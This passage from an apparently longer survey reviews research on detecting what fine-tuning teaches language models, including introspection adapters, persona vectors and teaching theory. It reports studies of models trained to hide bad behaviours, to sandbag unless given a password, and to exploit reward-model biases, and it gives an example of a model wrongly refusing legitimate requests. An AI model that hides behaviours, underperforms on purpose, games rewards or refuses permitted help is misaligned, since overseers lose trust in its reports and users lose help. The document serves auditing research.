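3. If an example activates a worrying feature, a trusted person or language model reviews it. The reading may be justified, for instance when the assistant is dealing with a scammer.
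4. Developers discard the remaining doubtful examples and generate new ones.

The author warns against going further and adjusting the process that writes the examples until fewer are flagged, because this might produce examples with the same faults in a form the tools can't detect. Discarding flagged examples is less risky, because whatever gets past the filter would have been in the training data anyway.

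The author hasn't tested the proposal, for lack of money and computing power. It may also not work on a model that is already an assistant, because the model's activations may no longer amount to guesses about who wrote a text.

#### Persona vectors

Researchers have tested a related idea. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, look for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice, flattery or making things up. They instruct the model to show the trait in some answers and to avoid it in others, then subtract the average activations of the second group from those of the first. To screen a dataset, they compare each training response y to a prompt x with the response y′ that the model would have given by itself:

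d = average of [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ] · v

Here a is the average activations over a response, v is the trait direction, and the dot product measures how far the difference points along v. Without the comparison with y′, any answer to a question about a villain would look malicious. A large d means the examples read as more malicious than the model's own answers, which is close to p(a | t) − p(a) in the simplified calculation.

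Chen and colleagues report that this measure predicted which datasets would strengthen a trait and helped identify the individual examples responsible. This makes persona vectors the better supported of the two approaches. Their main weakness is that someone has to name the trait first. A developer would probably not think to measure how nineteenth-century a list of bird names is, but a sparse autoencoder might reveal this without anyone looking for it.

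Some evidence suggests that such features can predict the effects of training. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) uses them to forecast, before fine-tuning, which subjects a model will get better or worse at. Simpler measures, such as how similar the model's activations are on the training and test material, didn't correlate strongly with the actual changes. These results concern task performance, so they only indirectly support using the features to predict a model's character.

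#### Judging predictions

A language model can also read the data and try to predict the effects of training on it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a judge model the dataset and tells it to predict how a model trained on that data will behave, even on unrelated subjects, listing the most likely changes first. This takes little compute, and nobody has to name a trait in advance. But a judge that sees only the data can't predict different effects for different models, and the insecure code had opposite effects on different versions of one model.

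Any forecast also needs a baseline. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on data with no intended trait. The probability that they would name a particular animal still went up or down during training, in no consistent direction. It fluctuated most for animals that were initially likely answers (with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings). A predicted rise in a trait therefore means little unless it exceeds the change in a model trained on neutral data.

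### Asking a trained model what has changed

Other methods examine the model after training. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are fairly easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers gave a language-model agent information about how the model's activations differed before and after fine-tuning, and the agent could identify what the training had been for. This worked even when the "before" model was a base model, so the difference also included what the model had learned about being an assistant.

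The traces are stronger on some inputs than others. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fine-tuning changed activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts related to the training material as on neutral ones. A tester who doesn't know what the model has learned may therefore try prompts on which the traces are weak.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe the change themselves. They used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can add to a model without altering the rest. The method works backwards from known answers:

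1. The researchers choose a topic, such as basketball, and have a language model write responses full of references to it.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on these responses. The copy learns to mention the topic only when a message starts with a secret code.
3. They repeat this for thousands of topics, each with its own copy and its own code.
4. They train a single adapter so that, when it is attached to any of the copies, the model answers the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

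If Mᵢ is the i-th copy, A the adapter, q the question and yᵢ the right answer, the last step lowers

loss = − average over i of log p(yᵢ | q), computed with Mᵢ + A

Only A changes during this step. Every copy gets the same question, so the adapter has to use whatever differs between copies.

Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others with new topics. They made a second set from invented news stories, in which the adapter had to name the headline behind the stories. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters:

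| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Each adapter did very well on its own task. The topic adapter did about as well as a tester who knew the secret code and could ask 20 questions with it. It also worked when an invisible character replaced the code. But neither adapter worked on the other task.

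The adapters couldn't report the codes either. An adapter trained to name the code instead of the topic got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models tested. The researchers suggest that a network can recognise a code without being able to produce it, just as a program can check a password against a scrambled copy without containing the password. For a teacher, this means a model may report a habit correctly and still be unable to identify when it appears.

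#### A wider range of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome the poor transfer between tasks by using larger models and more varied training. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories. Some had harmless quirks, some gave dangerous advice in a certain role, some followed a crude rule such as always choosing the cheapest home, and some deliberately underperformed unless given a password. After training the adapter in the ordinary way, they ran a round of DPO on pairs of more and less accurate reports to discourage it from making things up.

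The most demanding test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden bad behaviours. Other researchers had trained these models not to confess. An investigating agent questions each model with the help of one tool, then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right, which is a generous standard. With the adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, a modest lead over the 53% it achieved with the next-best tool. With the best tool that examines the network's internals, it succeeded 44% of the time.

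The adapter worked much better with larger models. On new behaviours from the categories it had trained on, accuracy rose from 37.7% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, accuracy stayed below 10% at every size. More varied training also helped, but on AuditBench the improvement stopped after five categories.

Shenoy and colleagues believe the adapter mostly brings out information that the model already has in usable form. In one experiment, they replaced the adapter with a single fixed list of numbers added to one layer's activations, and this alone more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

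Another test is more relevant to judging what a model has understood. It used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the network that scores answers during training. The trained model had learned 52 separate habits that all served this aim. Its answers disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and only 2 without it. One of the 16 was a habit that the model had never practised in training but had generalised to. However, its answers never mentioned the aim behind the habits, and other aims could have produced the same ones.

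#### False reports

The adapters also produce false positives. When Shenoy and colleagues applied them to models without the behaviours in the training set, the output tended to describe such behaviours anyway, especially with the original model, before any fine-tuning. Results also depend on which models an adapter was trained on. Adding many models with harmless, helpful roles to the training set cut the average rate at which the adapter identified one group of bad behaviours from 40.5% to 25.6%.

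A test on two models that secretly underperformed shows what such errors mean in practice. The adapter claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its responses about these models, and in 15.8% of its responses about other misbehaving models that didn't underperform. The difference is promising because ten earlier methods had failed to detect these two reliably. But suppose a developer thinks that one model in ten underperforms on purpose. By Bayes' rule, one such claim raises the probability only to

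0.10 × 0.330 / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 19%

The details were usually wrong as well. The adapter's output typically described the model as needing a password for a certain subject, as the models in its training set did. The researchers also had no well-behaved fine-tuned models of the same type for comparison, so they don't claim to have shown that the adapter detects underperformance.

### Side effects nobody intended

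In all these experiments, someone had deliberately implanted the behaviour. The bird model's views on women were a side effect, and developers would most want to know about changes of that kind. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) therefore downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published, mostly for their own purposes.

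They tested each model on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and had a language model score each response from 1 to 5 for compliance. The change in a category is the average score after fine-tuning minus the original model's average. If a model went from 2.0 to 2.6 on fraud, the change would be +0.6 and the model would count as riskier. The adapter has to report this change when asked about the category.

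Yoshida and colleagues also designed a new adapter. A standard adapter adds its own output to the fine-tuned layer's output. The new one receives the original layer's output and the change made by fine-tuning as separate inputs, so it can process the change directly.

Each score in the table is the average of accuracy and macro-F1, which weights every label equally and so penalises a method that always gives the same answer. The figures cover two original models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the probe on activations from the same fine-tuned models.

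| Method | New models | New categories | New models and categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuned model without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| New adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Asking the fine-tuned models directly was much less accurate than always giving the most common label. The adapters clearly learned something, but on new models and new categories they did little better than that guess. For the smaller model, the new adapter predicted the right direction (safer, unchanged or riskier) 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the most common label.

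The probe often did as well as an adapter, but it can't write a description, so Yoshida and colleagues also had the adapters write free-form reports. They compared these with ten reference reports that a language model had written after reading responses from both the original and the fine-tuned model. The adapters did much better than fine-tuned models without an adapter, and the new adapter did best. But an adapter could also raise its score by learning what fine-tuning usually does to a model and writing that in every report. To rule this out, the researchers could score each report against a different model's references and see whether the score drops.

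### Telling a report from a guess

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an accurate report can easily mislead. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce the report from the input alone. Second, the report must come from a representation of the model's own internal state, beyond the ordinary processing of the task.

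Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, researchers computed a label from a model's activations as it read short descriptions of right and wrong actions, and the model learned to predict the label from examples. But the label was closely related to the meaning of the descriptions. When Singh and colleagues used arbitrary labels based on the activations but not on the meaning, accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the same label.

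Another experiment asked models how strongly they held to a fact when the prompt contradicted it. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did at least as well as the models.

In a third experiment, researchers altered a model's activations directly and asked whether it noticed, so the model couldn't infer the answer from its input. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations here too, even though the instructions explained the difference. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual, but not what it was.

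Adapters that describe fine-tuning have a stronger claim to privileged access. Goel and colleagues point out that the prompt contains no information about how a model's weights have changed, so any information about the change must come from inside the model. When a hundred models receive the same question and each outputs its own topic, guessing the same topic every time cannot explain the results. The second condition matters less to a developer, who needs a correct report but doesn't need to know whether the model represents its own states.

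The argument is weaker for reports that are right only some of the time, because an adapter could score well by describing common behaviours. Several comparisons help to determine whether an adapter is doing this.

| Comparison | Result if the report is a plausible guess | Result if it depends on what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Score the report against another model's behaviour | Similar score | Much lower score |
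| Ask a model fine-tuned on neutral data | Similar claims | Few or no such claims |
| Have a language model predict the changes from the training data | Equally good | Worse, at least for surprising side effects |
| Replace the internal effect of fine-tuning with that of another model | Same report | Report changes to match the other model |

Shenoy and colleagues found a high rate of false reports, which is a bad sign for the second comparison. They also ran a smaller experiment, closer to the first comparison, in which they trained an adapter on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a given behaviour. The adapter's accuracy rose above 90%.

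The third comparison is useful because a developer who has the training data may not need the adapter. The adapter adds information if, for example, a language model that reads the bird names predicts only "gives old names for birds", while the adapter reports that the trained model answers as if it were the nineteenth century. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes similar controls for reports about altered activations. It scores each report against a trial with no alteration, a random alteration with a matched impact, an observer who sees only the visible output, and a linear probe on the same activations.

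The fourth comparison tests whether the report has the right cause, meaning that if the internal property changes, the report should change with it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls this grounding and treats it as separate from accuracy. Yoshida and colleagues tested for grounding in ten pairs of fine-tuned models. In each pair, one model had become safer in some category and the other riskier. They gave both models the same question and copied parts of one model's activations into the other. With the new adapter, copying only the effects of fine-tuning moved the answer towards the other model's correct answer. With the standard adapter, the effect was smaller and sometimes in the wrong direction, so a correct answer from a standard adapter may depend less on what fine-tuning changed. They chose pairs in which both models had always answered correctly, so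 the test doesn't show how often the reports are grounded in general.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that some models learned to describe their own preferences faithfully after training only on decisions. In those models, the preferences were represented in the same place as the apparent mechanism for reporting them. The method can distinguish groups of models but cannot yet assess a single model. The preferences were also very simple.

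A developer could first try each lesson on a spare copy of the model and use an adapter to see what the copy reports. An unexpected report would suggest new cases to test, such as questions about gender roles after a lesson on birds. But an adapter is made for a particular original model, and each completed lesson changes that model. Shenoy and colleagues found that when a behaviour was present before the adapter's training began, the adapter reported it in only 8% to 10% of responses, compared with 22% to 26% when fine-tuning added the behaviour afterwards. A developer who trained a new adapter for each stage would therefore be less likely to discover a misreading from an earlier one.

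## Teaching a learner that can be questioned

The bird names changed a model's views because several rules fitted them and nobody knew which of them the model might learn. A teacher can try to choose examples that fit only one rule, or can question the learner after each lesson and use the answers to choose the next examples. Theorists have worked out what each approach can achieve with a simple learner that picks a rule from a fixed list.

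### Examples that leave only one rule

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how many examples a teacher needs. Let C be the list of rules the learner considers, each of which answers yes or no for every possible input. A teaching set for a rule c is a set of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension of C is

TD(C) = the largest value, over all rules c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

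In other words, it is the number of examples the teacher needs for the hardest rule on the list.

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and the learner considers only thresholds, rules that label numbers yes from some point upwards and no below it. There are 1,001 of these, including the one that labels every number no. To teach the threshold 358, the teacher shows that 357 is a no and 358 is a yes. Every other threshold gets at least one of these wrong. The rules that label every number yes or every number no need only one example each, so the teaching dimension is 2, and it would still be 2 with a million numbers.

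*A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares teaching with other ways of learning a threshold. After n random examples, a learner's error is about 1/n. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the remaining range each time, so its error after n questions is about 1/2ⁿ. Finding a threshold among the numbers up to 1,000 takes about ten questions this way, while a teacher who knows the answer needs two examples.

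A teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing in advance that the example 358, whatever its label, means the threshold is 358. Goldman and Kearns rule this out by requiring the examples to work for every learner that picks a rule consistent with them.

Some simple rules are very hard to teach. If the learner considers "yes to every number" and also, for each number, the rule "yes to everything except this one", each example eliminates only one alternative, so teaching "yes to every number" takes all 1,000 examples. Kripke's sceptic relies on a similar list of variants of addition. But if the learner never considers "yes to every number", the teacher can teach any of the remaining rules with one example, the number that rule excludes. The difficulty therefore depends as much on the other rules the learner considers as on the rule itself. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio,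 2001) showed that for some classes of short logical formulas the number of examples grows exponentially, and that finding the best examples can be computationally intractable.

### A teacher who doesn't know the candidates

Two examples are enough to teach a threshold only if the teacher knows that the learner considers no other kind of rule. Nobody has a list of the rules a neural network might consider. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues proved in *Teaching a black-box learner* (2019) that a teacher without such a list may have to show the learner every example.

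One of their proofs works as follows with three measurements. The intended rule is to say yes when all the measurements are positive.

| Object | Measurements | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| B | 2, 1, 3 | Yes |
| C | 2, 3, 1 | Yes |
| D | −1, −2, −3 | No |
| E | −2, −1, −3 | No |
| F | −2, −3, −1 | No |

The learner looks at only one measurement and sets a threshold on it, but the teacher doesn't know which measurement it uses. If it uses the first measurement, the teacher needs to show only A and D, the closest objects to zero on either side. But if the teacher shows every object except C and the learner uses the third measurement, the learner may set its threshold at 1.5, which fits all five lessons but gets C wrong. The same can happen with any other object the teacher leaves out, so the teacher has to show all six. With 100 measurements, the same construction has 200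 objects, and the teacher has to show them all even though any particular learner needs only two.

### Questioning between lessons

Dasgupta and colleagues then let the teacher test the learner. After each lesson, the learner hands over its current rule as a black box, meaning that the teacher can see its answers but not how it works. Let m be the number of possible inputs, N an upper limit on the number of rules the learner considers, and δ the chance of failure that the teacher accepts. The procedure is:

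1. The teacher gives every input a weight of 1/m and draws a random cut-off for it from an exponential distribution with rate ln(N/δ), so that most cut-offs are small.
2. The teacher tests the learner's current rule on every input and lists its mistakes. If there are none, the teaching is over.
3. Otherwise, the teacher doubles the weights of all the inputs the learner got wrong, and keeps doubling them until they add up to at least 1. Any input whose weight passes its cut-off for the first time becomes a teaching example.
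4. The learner picks a rule that fits all the examples so far, and the teacher returns to step 2.

Inputs that the learner keeps getting wrong gain weight and are therefore likely to end up in a lesson. If t is the size of the smallest teaching set, the expected number of examples is at most

(1 + t × log₂(2m)) × (ln N + ln(1/δ))

The first factor comes from counting the doublings. Any wrong rule must fail on at least one of the t inputs in the smallest teaching set, or that set would not exclude it. Each doubling therefore doubles the weight of at least one of those t inputs. Since each weight starts at 1/m and never exceeds 2, there can be at most t × log₂(2m) doublings.

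For a learner of thresholds and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives these figures:

| Possible inputs | Teacher knows the candidates | Teacher questions the learner (upper bound) | Teacher does neither (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 227 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 721 | 1,000,000 |

Dasgupta and colleagues also used the procedure to shrink training sets. A standard classifier needed 19 of 4,000 points, chosen in five batches, to come within one percentage point of its accuracy when trained on all of them. Another classifier needed 4,445 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

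The lessons are short, but the tests are long because the teacher checks every input in every round. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner must either check each input or use it as an example. The learner might be considering a rule that differs from the intended one on a single input, and only that input would reveal the difference. For this reason they recommend the procedure for teaching machines rather than people. It wouldn't work as it stands for a language model either, since nobody can list all possible prompts. The proof also assumes that the intended rule is among those the learner considers and that the learner never contradicts an example it has seen. A developer can't take either assumption for granted.

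*Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a related case in which teacher and learner represent the data differently. The teacher estimates the learner's current state by having it "take exams", which provably speeds up learning.

The teacher's job becomes easier if the learner can also answer "I don't know". In another of Dasgupta and colleagues' procedures, the learner gives this answer whenever the rules it still considers possible give different answers for an input. The teacher goes through the inputs in random order and gives the correct answer only for those on which the learner is unsure. For a threshold in the middle of the range from 1 to 1,000, this takes about 14 examples on average. A simple program can tell whether it is unsure by checking whether its list of possible rules contains at least one rule for each of the two answers. There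 is no equally reliable check for a large neural network.

### What a passed examination proves

A developer who can't test every input has to draw a sample. Suppose a learner is wrong on more than a fraction e of all inputs. The probability that it nevertheless answers m randomly chosen questions correctly is less than

(1 − e)ᵐ ≤ exp(−e × m)

To keep this probability below d, the examiner needs

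m ≥ ln(1/d) / e

To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the examiner must ask about 300 questions (ln(20)/0.01), and the learner must answer all of them correctly.

| Error rate to exclude | Questions for 95% confidence | Questions for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 47 |
| 1% | 300 | 461 |
| 0.1% | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |

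The questions also have to be new to the learner. A confidence of 95% means that a learner with a higher error rate would pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a learner that passes has a 95% chance of being good, since that also depends on how many bad learners take the examination. Retakes weaken the result. A learner that is wrong 1% of the time passes a 300-question examination about once in 20 attempts, so even with new questions each time, it will more likely than not pass within 14 attempts.

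An error rate also doesn't show which kinds of request a model gets wrong. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from someone locked out of their own home, and a model wrongly declines all of these requests but handles everything else correctly. Its error rate is 0.1%, and it would pass the 300-question examination 74% of the time.

The calculation applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the questions. If every sum in the examination uses numbers below 57, a learner of quus will pass no matter how many questions there are. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes this problem using the set of all rules with an error of at most ε on a given source of data. When ε is small, these rules give nearly identical answers on that source, so held-out examples from it can't distinguish them. An examination drawn from the training data therefore has the same gaps as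 the lessons. It is an even worse guide to how a model will respond to people who try to jailbreak it, because they search for the inputs on which it fails.

### A learner that asks which rule is meant

Lee and colleagues built a learner that forms several rules and finds questions whose answers would distinguish between them. Their example is a set of training pictures showing cows on grass and camels on sand. A network could learn to recognise the animal or the background, and either rule would label every training picture correctly. The teacher's label for a picture of a cow in the desert would show which rule the teacher meant. The same problem occurs in medicine. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain to treat it, so a classifier could learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

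Their network has a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which represents a different rule. Training pushes every head to label the training pictures correctly. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use it, and a penalty makes the heads' answers to these as unrelated as possible. For two heads, the penalty is their mutual information,

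I = Σ p(a, b) × log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of answers, p(a, b) is how often one head answers a while the other answers b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each head gives its answer overall. The penalty is zero when one head's answer reveals nothing about the other's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could then attend to the same feature as its neighbour and simply give the opposite answer on the new pictures. An optional second penalty discourages a head from giving the same answer to everything.

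The program then ranks the unlabelled pictures by how strongly the heads disagree, and a person labels the top few, usually 16. The program keeps the head that got the most of these right.

In one experiment, every water bird in the training pictures appeared in front of water and every land bird in front of land. The table shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

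| Method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained separately | 34.8% |
| The same, keeping the one that does best on the labelled questions | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to differ | 82.4% |

The middle row shows that questions help only if the intended rule is among the candidates. Two ordinary networks tend to learn the same easy rule, so it hardly matters which one the teacher picks. When the heads were trained to differ, four labels gave a better result than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

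The method also did well on tumour images from a hospital not in the training data, with 90.4% accuracy compared with 86.7% for the next best method. It did worse on celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% on its worst group when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

The unlabelled pictures have to include unusual cases. If none shows a cow away from grass, there is no picture on which the heads can disagree. For the model that declines to help burglars, someone would have to think to collect requests like the locked-out tenant's, though nobody would need to label them in advance. Disagreement is also harder to measure for an assistant than for a classifier, because two written answers can differ in wording and still follow the same rule.

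### A learner that shows its reasons

A teacher can sometimes choose between rules by looking at what each one responds to. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, each image combined a handwritten digit with a picture of a vehicle. Heat maps showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle, so a teacher could identify the right head from a single training image.

Explanatory interactive learning lets the teacher correct the learner's reasons as well as its answers. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a loop. The network picks an image, classifies it and marks the parts that most influenced its answer. An expert then corrects the answer or the marked parts. The method is mainly for cases where the answer is right but the reason is wrong, because an ordinary label would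 only confirm the network's mistake.

The correction can take the form of new examples. The program copies the image, scrambles the part that the expert called irrelevant and keeps the label, so a rule that depends on that part no longer fits all the examples. Alternatively, training can include the penalty

λ × Σ (A_d × g_d)²

where g_d measures how strongly region d of the image affects the network's output, A_d is 1 if the expert has ruled the region out and 0 if not, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

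Schramowski and colleagues first tried both forms with a simulated expert. They added a small grey patch to a corner of each picture in a set of clothing images. In the training pictures the shade of the patch revealed the type of garment, but in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, the network's test accuracy was 48%. It rose to 82% with one scrambled copy of each training picture, and to 85% with three copies or with the penalty.

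#### Leaves judged by the gel beneath them

The main experiment used images of discs cut from sugar beet leaves and placed on a nutrient gel. Some leaves were healthy and others were infected with a fungus. The images recorded many wavelengths of light, including some beyond the visible range. A network learned to tell healthy from infected samples with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high for such a hard task. Heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the gel, which reflected light differently under infected leaves. It did this even when the leaf had visible spots.

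A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for relying on anything outside the leaf. They had no images free of the background problem, so they tested the original and retrained networks on images whose background they had replaced.

| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
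| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background set to the average of the non-leaf areas | 81% | 87% |
| Background set to the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network scores lower on the original images, so a developer comparing the two on an ordinary test would keep the uncorrected one, which bases its classifications on the gel. That network did no better than guessing on images with the last kind of background.

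After the correction, the heat maps highlighted only the leaf. This is weaker evidence than the last two rows of the table, because the penalty acts on the same quantities that the maps display. Even the corrected network lost accuracy when the background changed. It may still have used the gel a little, or the artificial backgrounds may have lowered its accuracy in other ways. With ordinary colour photographs, the researchers couldn't get a network to ignore the background completely.

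#### When the stated reason is not the real one

The method assumes that the explanations show what actually influenced the answer. Schramowski and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. For example, one of their own tools uses random sampling to estimate which parts of an image matter, so it can give different explanations for the same answer. They ran it ten times and kept the parts it identified most often.

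An explanation can also change how much people trust a system. In one study, 106 people watched a simulated AI system learn to classify small patterns of black and white squares, with its accuracy rising to 100%. Some saw no explanations, some saw explanations that settled on the correct rule, and others saw explanations that settled on a wrong one. Wrong explanations reduced trust even when all the answers were right. Judging a system by its explanations is sensible if they accurately describe how it decides, but it means that a system with plausible, inaccurate explanations could gain trust it hasn't earned.

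This is a particular risk with language models, which can explain themselves fluently. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, a model sometimes quoted its charter and then chose the more profitable crew. Correcting such an explanation might improve its wording without changing the choice.

#### The cost of corrections

Marking the irrelevant parts of an image takes longer than labelling it, and Schramowski and colleagues don't know how many corrections a network needs. The leaf experiment needed little of this work because one judgement by the biologist applied to every image. Reasons that hold only for a particular case are harder to use. *Talking Back* (2025) discusses a database tool in which users mark the rows they want and could also mark the columns that matter. If a column matters for every row, the program can ignore the other columns. If it matters for only one row, the learning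 algorithm may need substantial changes. Ethical reasons often hold only for particular cases. For example, a mention of locks in a request is important in some conversations and irrelevant in others.

Learning from users' corrections of explanations is not yet routine. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (2026) lists it as future research for systems that recommend products. Other researchers are studying the people who give the corrections. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) examines the effects of the order in which people see explanations. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) compares people who can correct a text classifier's explanations with people who can correct only its decisions and people who can correct nothing.

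### Language models that ask questions

A language model can ask its user what a request means, but it seldom does. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When asked to answer the same questions, they typically gave an answer in more than 95% of cases, and no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

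Su and Cardie conclude that models can recognize more ambiguity than their responses show, and suspect that training rewards direct answers. The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition may be a tendency to label questions ambiguous. The prompt told them to answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so current models may behave differently, although *Let Me Clarify* (2026) also describes clarifying questions as rare in practice.

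A model can ask too many questions, as Google DeepMind found when its model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) argues that a question is worth the user's time only if the answer would change what the model does. Its method uses reinforcement learning to train a small add-on that decides when to ask, without changing the language model itself. *Let Me Clarify* adds that the right number of questions depends on the user, because a request that is ambiguous from one person may be clear from another.

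These questions are about a user's request, and the answers usually matter only for that conversation, whereas a pupil's questions about a lesson could affect what it learns. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) tried this with mathematics in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*. One model taught another by solving problems, and the learner could ask one question about each solution. The researchers then trained the learner on the solutions and the answers to its questions. Learners that asked questions did better on all eight test sets than learners that received only the solutions.

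Larger learners gained more from asking questions. On one test set, a model with 32 billion parameters improved on its untrained accuracy by 25.7% with questions and 18.2% without. On another, a model with 1.5 billion parameters improved by 5.0% with questions and 3.8% without. However, the learners that asked questions also received more text to train on, so the benefit may come from the longer explanations rather than from asking. Training another group on answers to somebody else's questions would help show whether asking itself makes a difference.

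In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained models to ask better questions. A student model with 7 billion parameters could ask a 72-billion-parameter teacher five questions about a problem the student usually failed. The teacher was not allowed to reveal the final answer. After each reply, the researchers let the student try the problem five times and recorded how often at least one attempt was correct. Over the whole conversation, this success rate on mathematics problems rose by 85 percentage points for one student and 78 for another. The replies may have contained most of the solution, so it is hard to say how much the students worked out for themselves.

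To improve the questions, the researchers had the student propose several at each turn, put them all to the teacher, and checked which reply helped the student most. They then used DPO to train the student to prefer the most useful question. Trained students needed three fewer turns to do as well as untrained ones. The best time to test the student depended on the subject. In mathematics, it worked best for the teacher to mark an attempt before the student's first question, which immediately raised the success rate by about 20 points. In programming, it was better to wait until the middle of the conversation, perhaps because an early wrong attempt misled the student.

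The training improved how the students asked questions, but what they learned about a particular problem lasted only for that conversation. The method also counts a question as good if it leads to a correct solution, whether or not it reveals a misunderstanding. That works for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but there is no such check for an answer about what a lesson on honesty was supposed to mean.

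Ambati and colleagues note that their method needs a reliable teacher. Using a stronger model as the teacher avoids the cost of human answers, but the student can then learn only that model's interpretation of the lesson.

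## Testing whether a model has a concept or only its definition

Teachers accept a good definition as a sign of understanding because a person who can define a haiku can almost certainly recognise one. Three projects from 2025 tested whether similar signs of understanding can be trusted in AI models. One compared models' definitions with their use of the same concepts, another gave a trained network a new task in a field it seemed to have mastered, and the third asked models for the rule behind each answer.

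### Keystone questions

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly, reject real haikus and write faulty ones, so almost any question about haikus will reveal the mistake.

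To make this precise, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

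A person who gets the keystone questions right must therefore have the concept. A model can get them all right while its interpretation still differs from f\*. This is called potemkin understanding, after the legendary fake villages. This invented example shows how it can happen.

| Who answers | Is "5, 7 and 5 syllables" the right definition? | Is this 5-7-5 poem a haiku? | Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku? |
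|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the concept | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone who misremembers the middle line | No | No | Yes |
| A model with potemkin understanding | Yes | No | Yes |

The question about the definition is useless by itself because the third row is possible. If only the first two rows were possible, that question would be a keystone.

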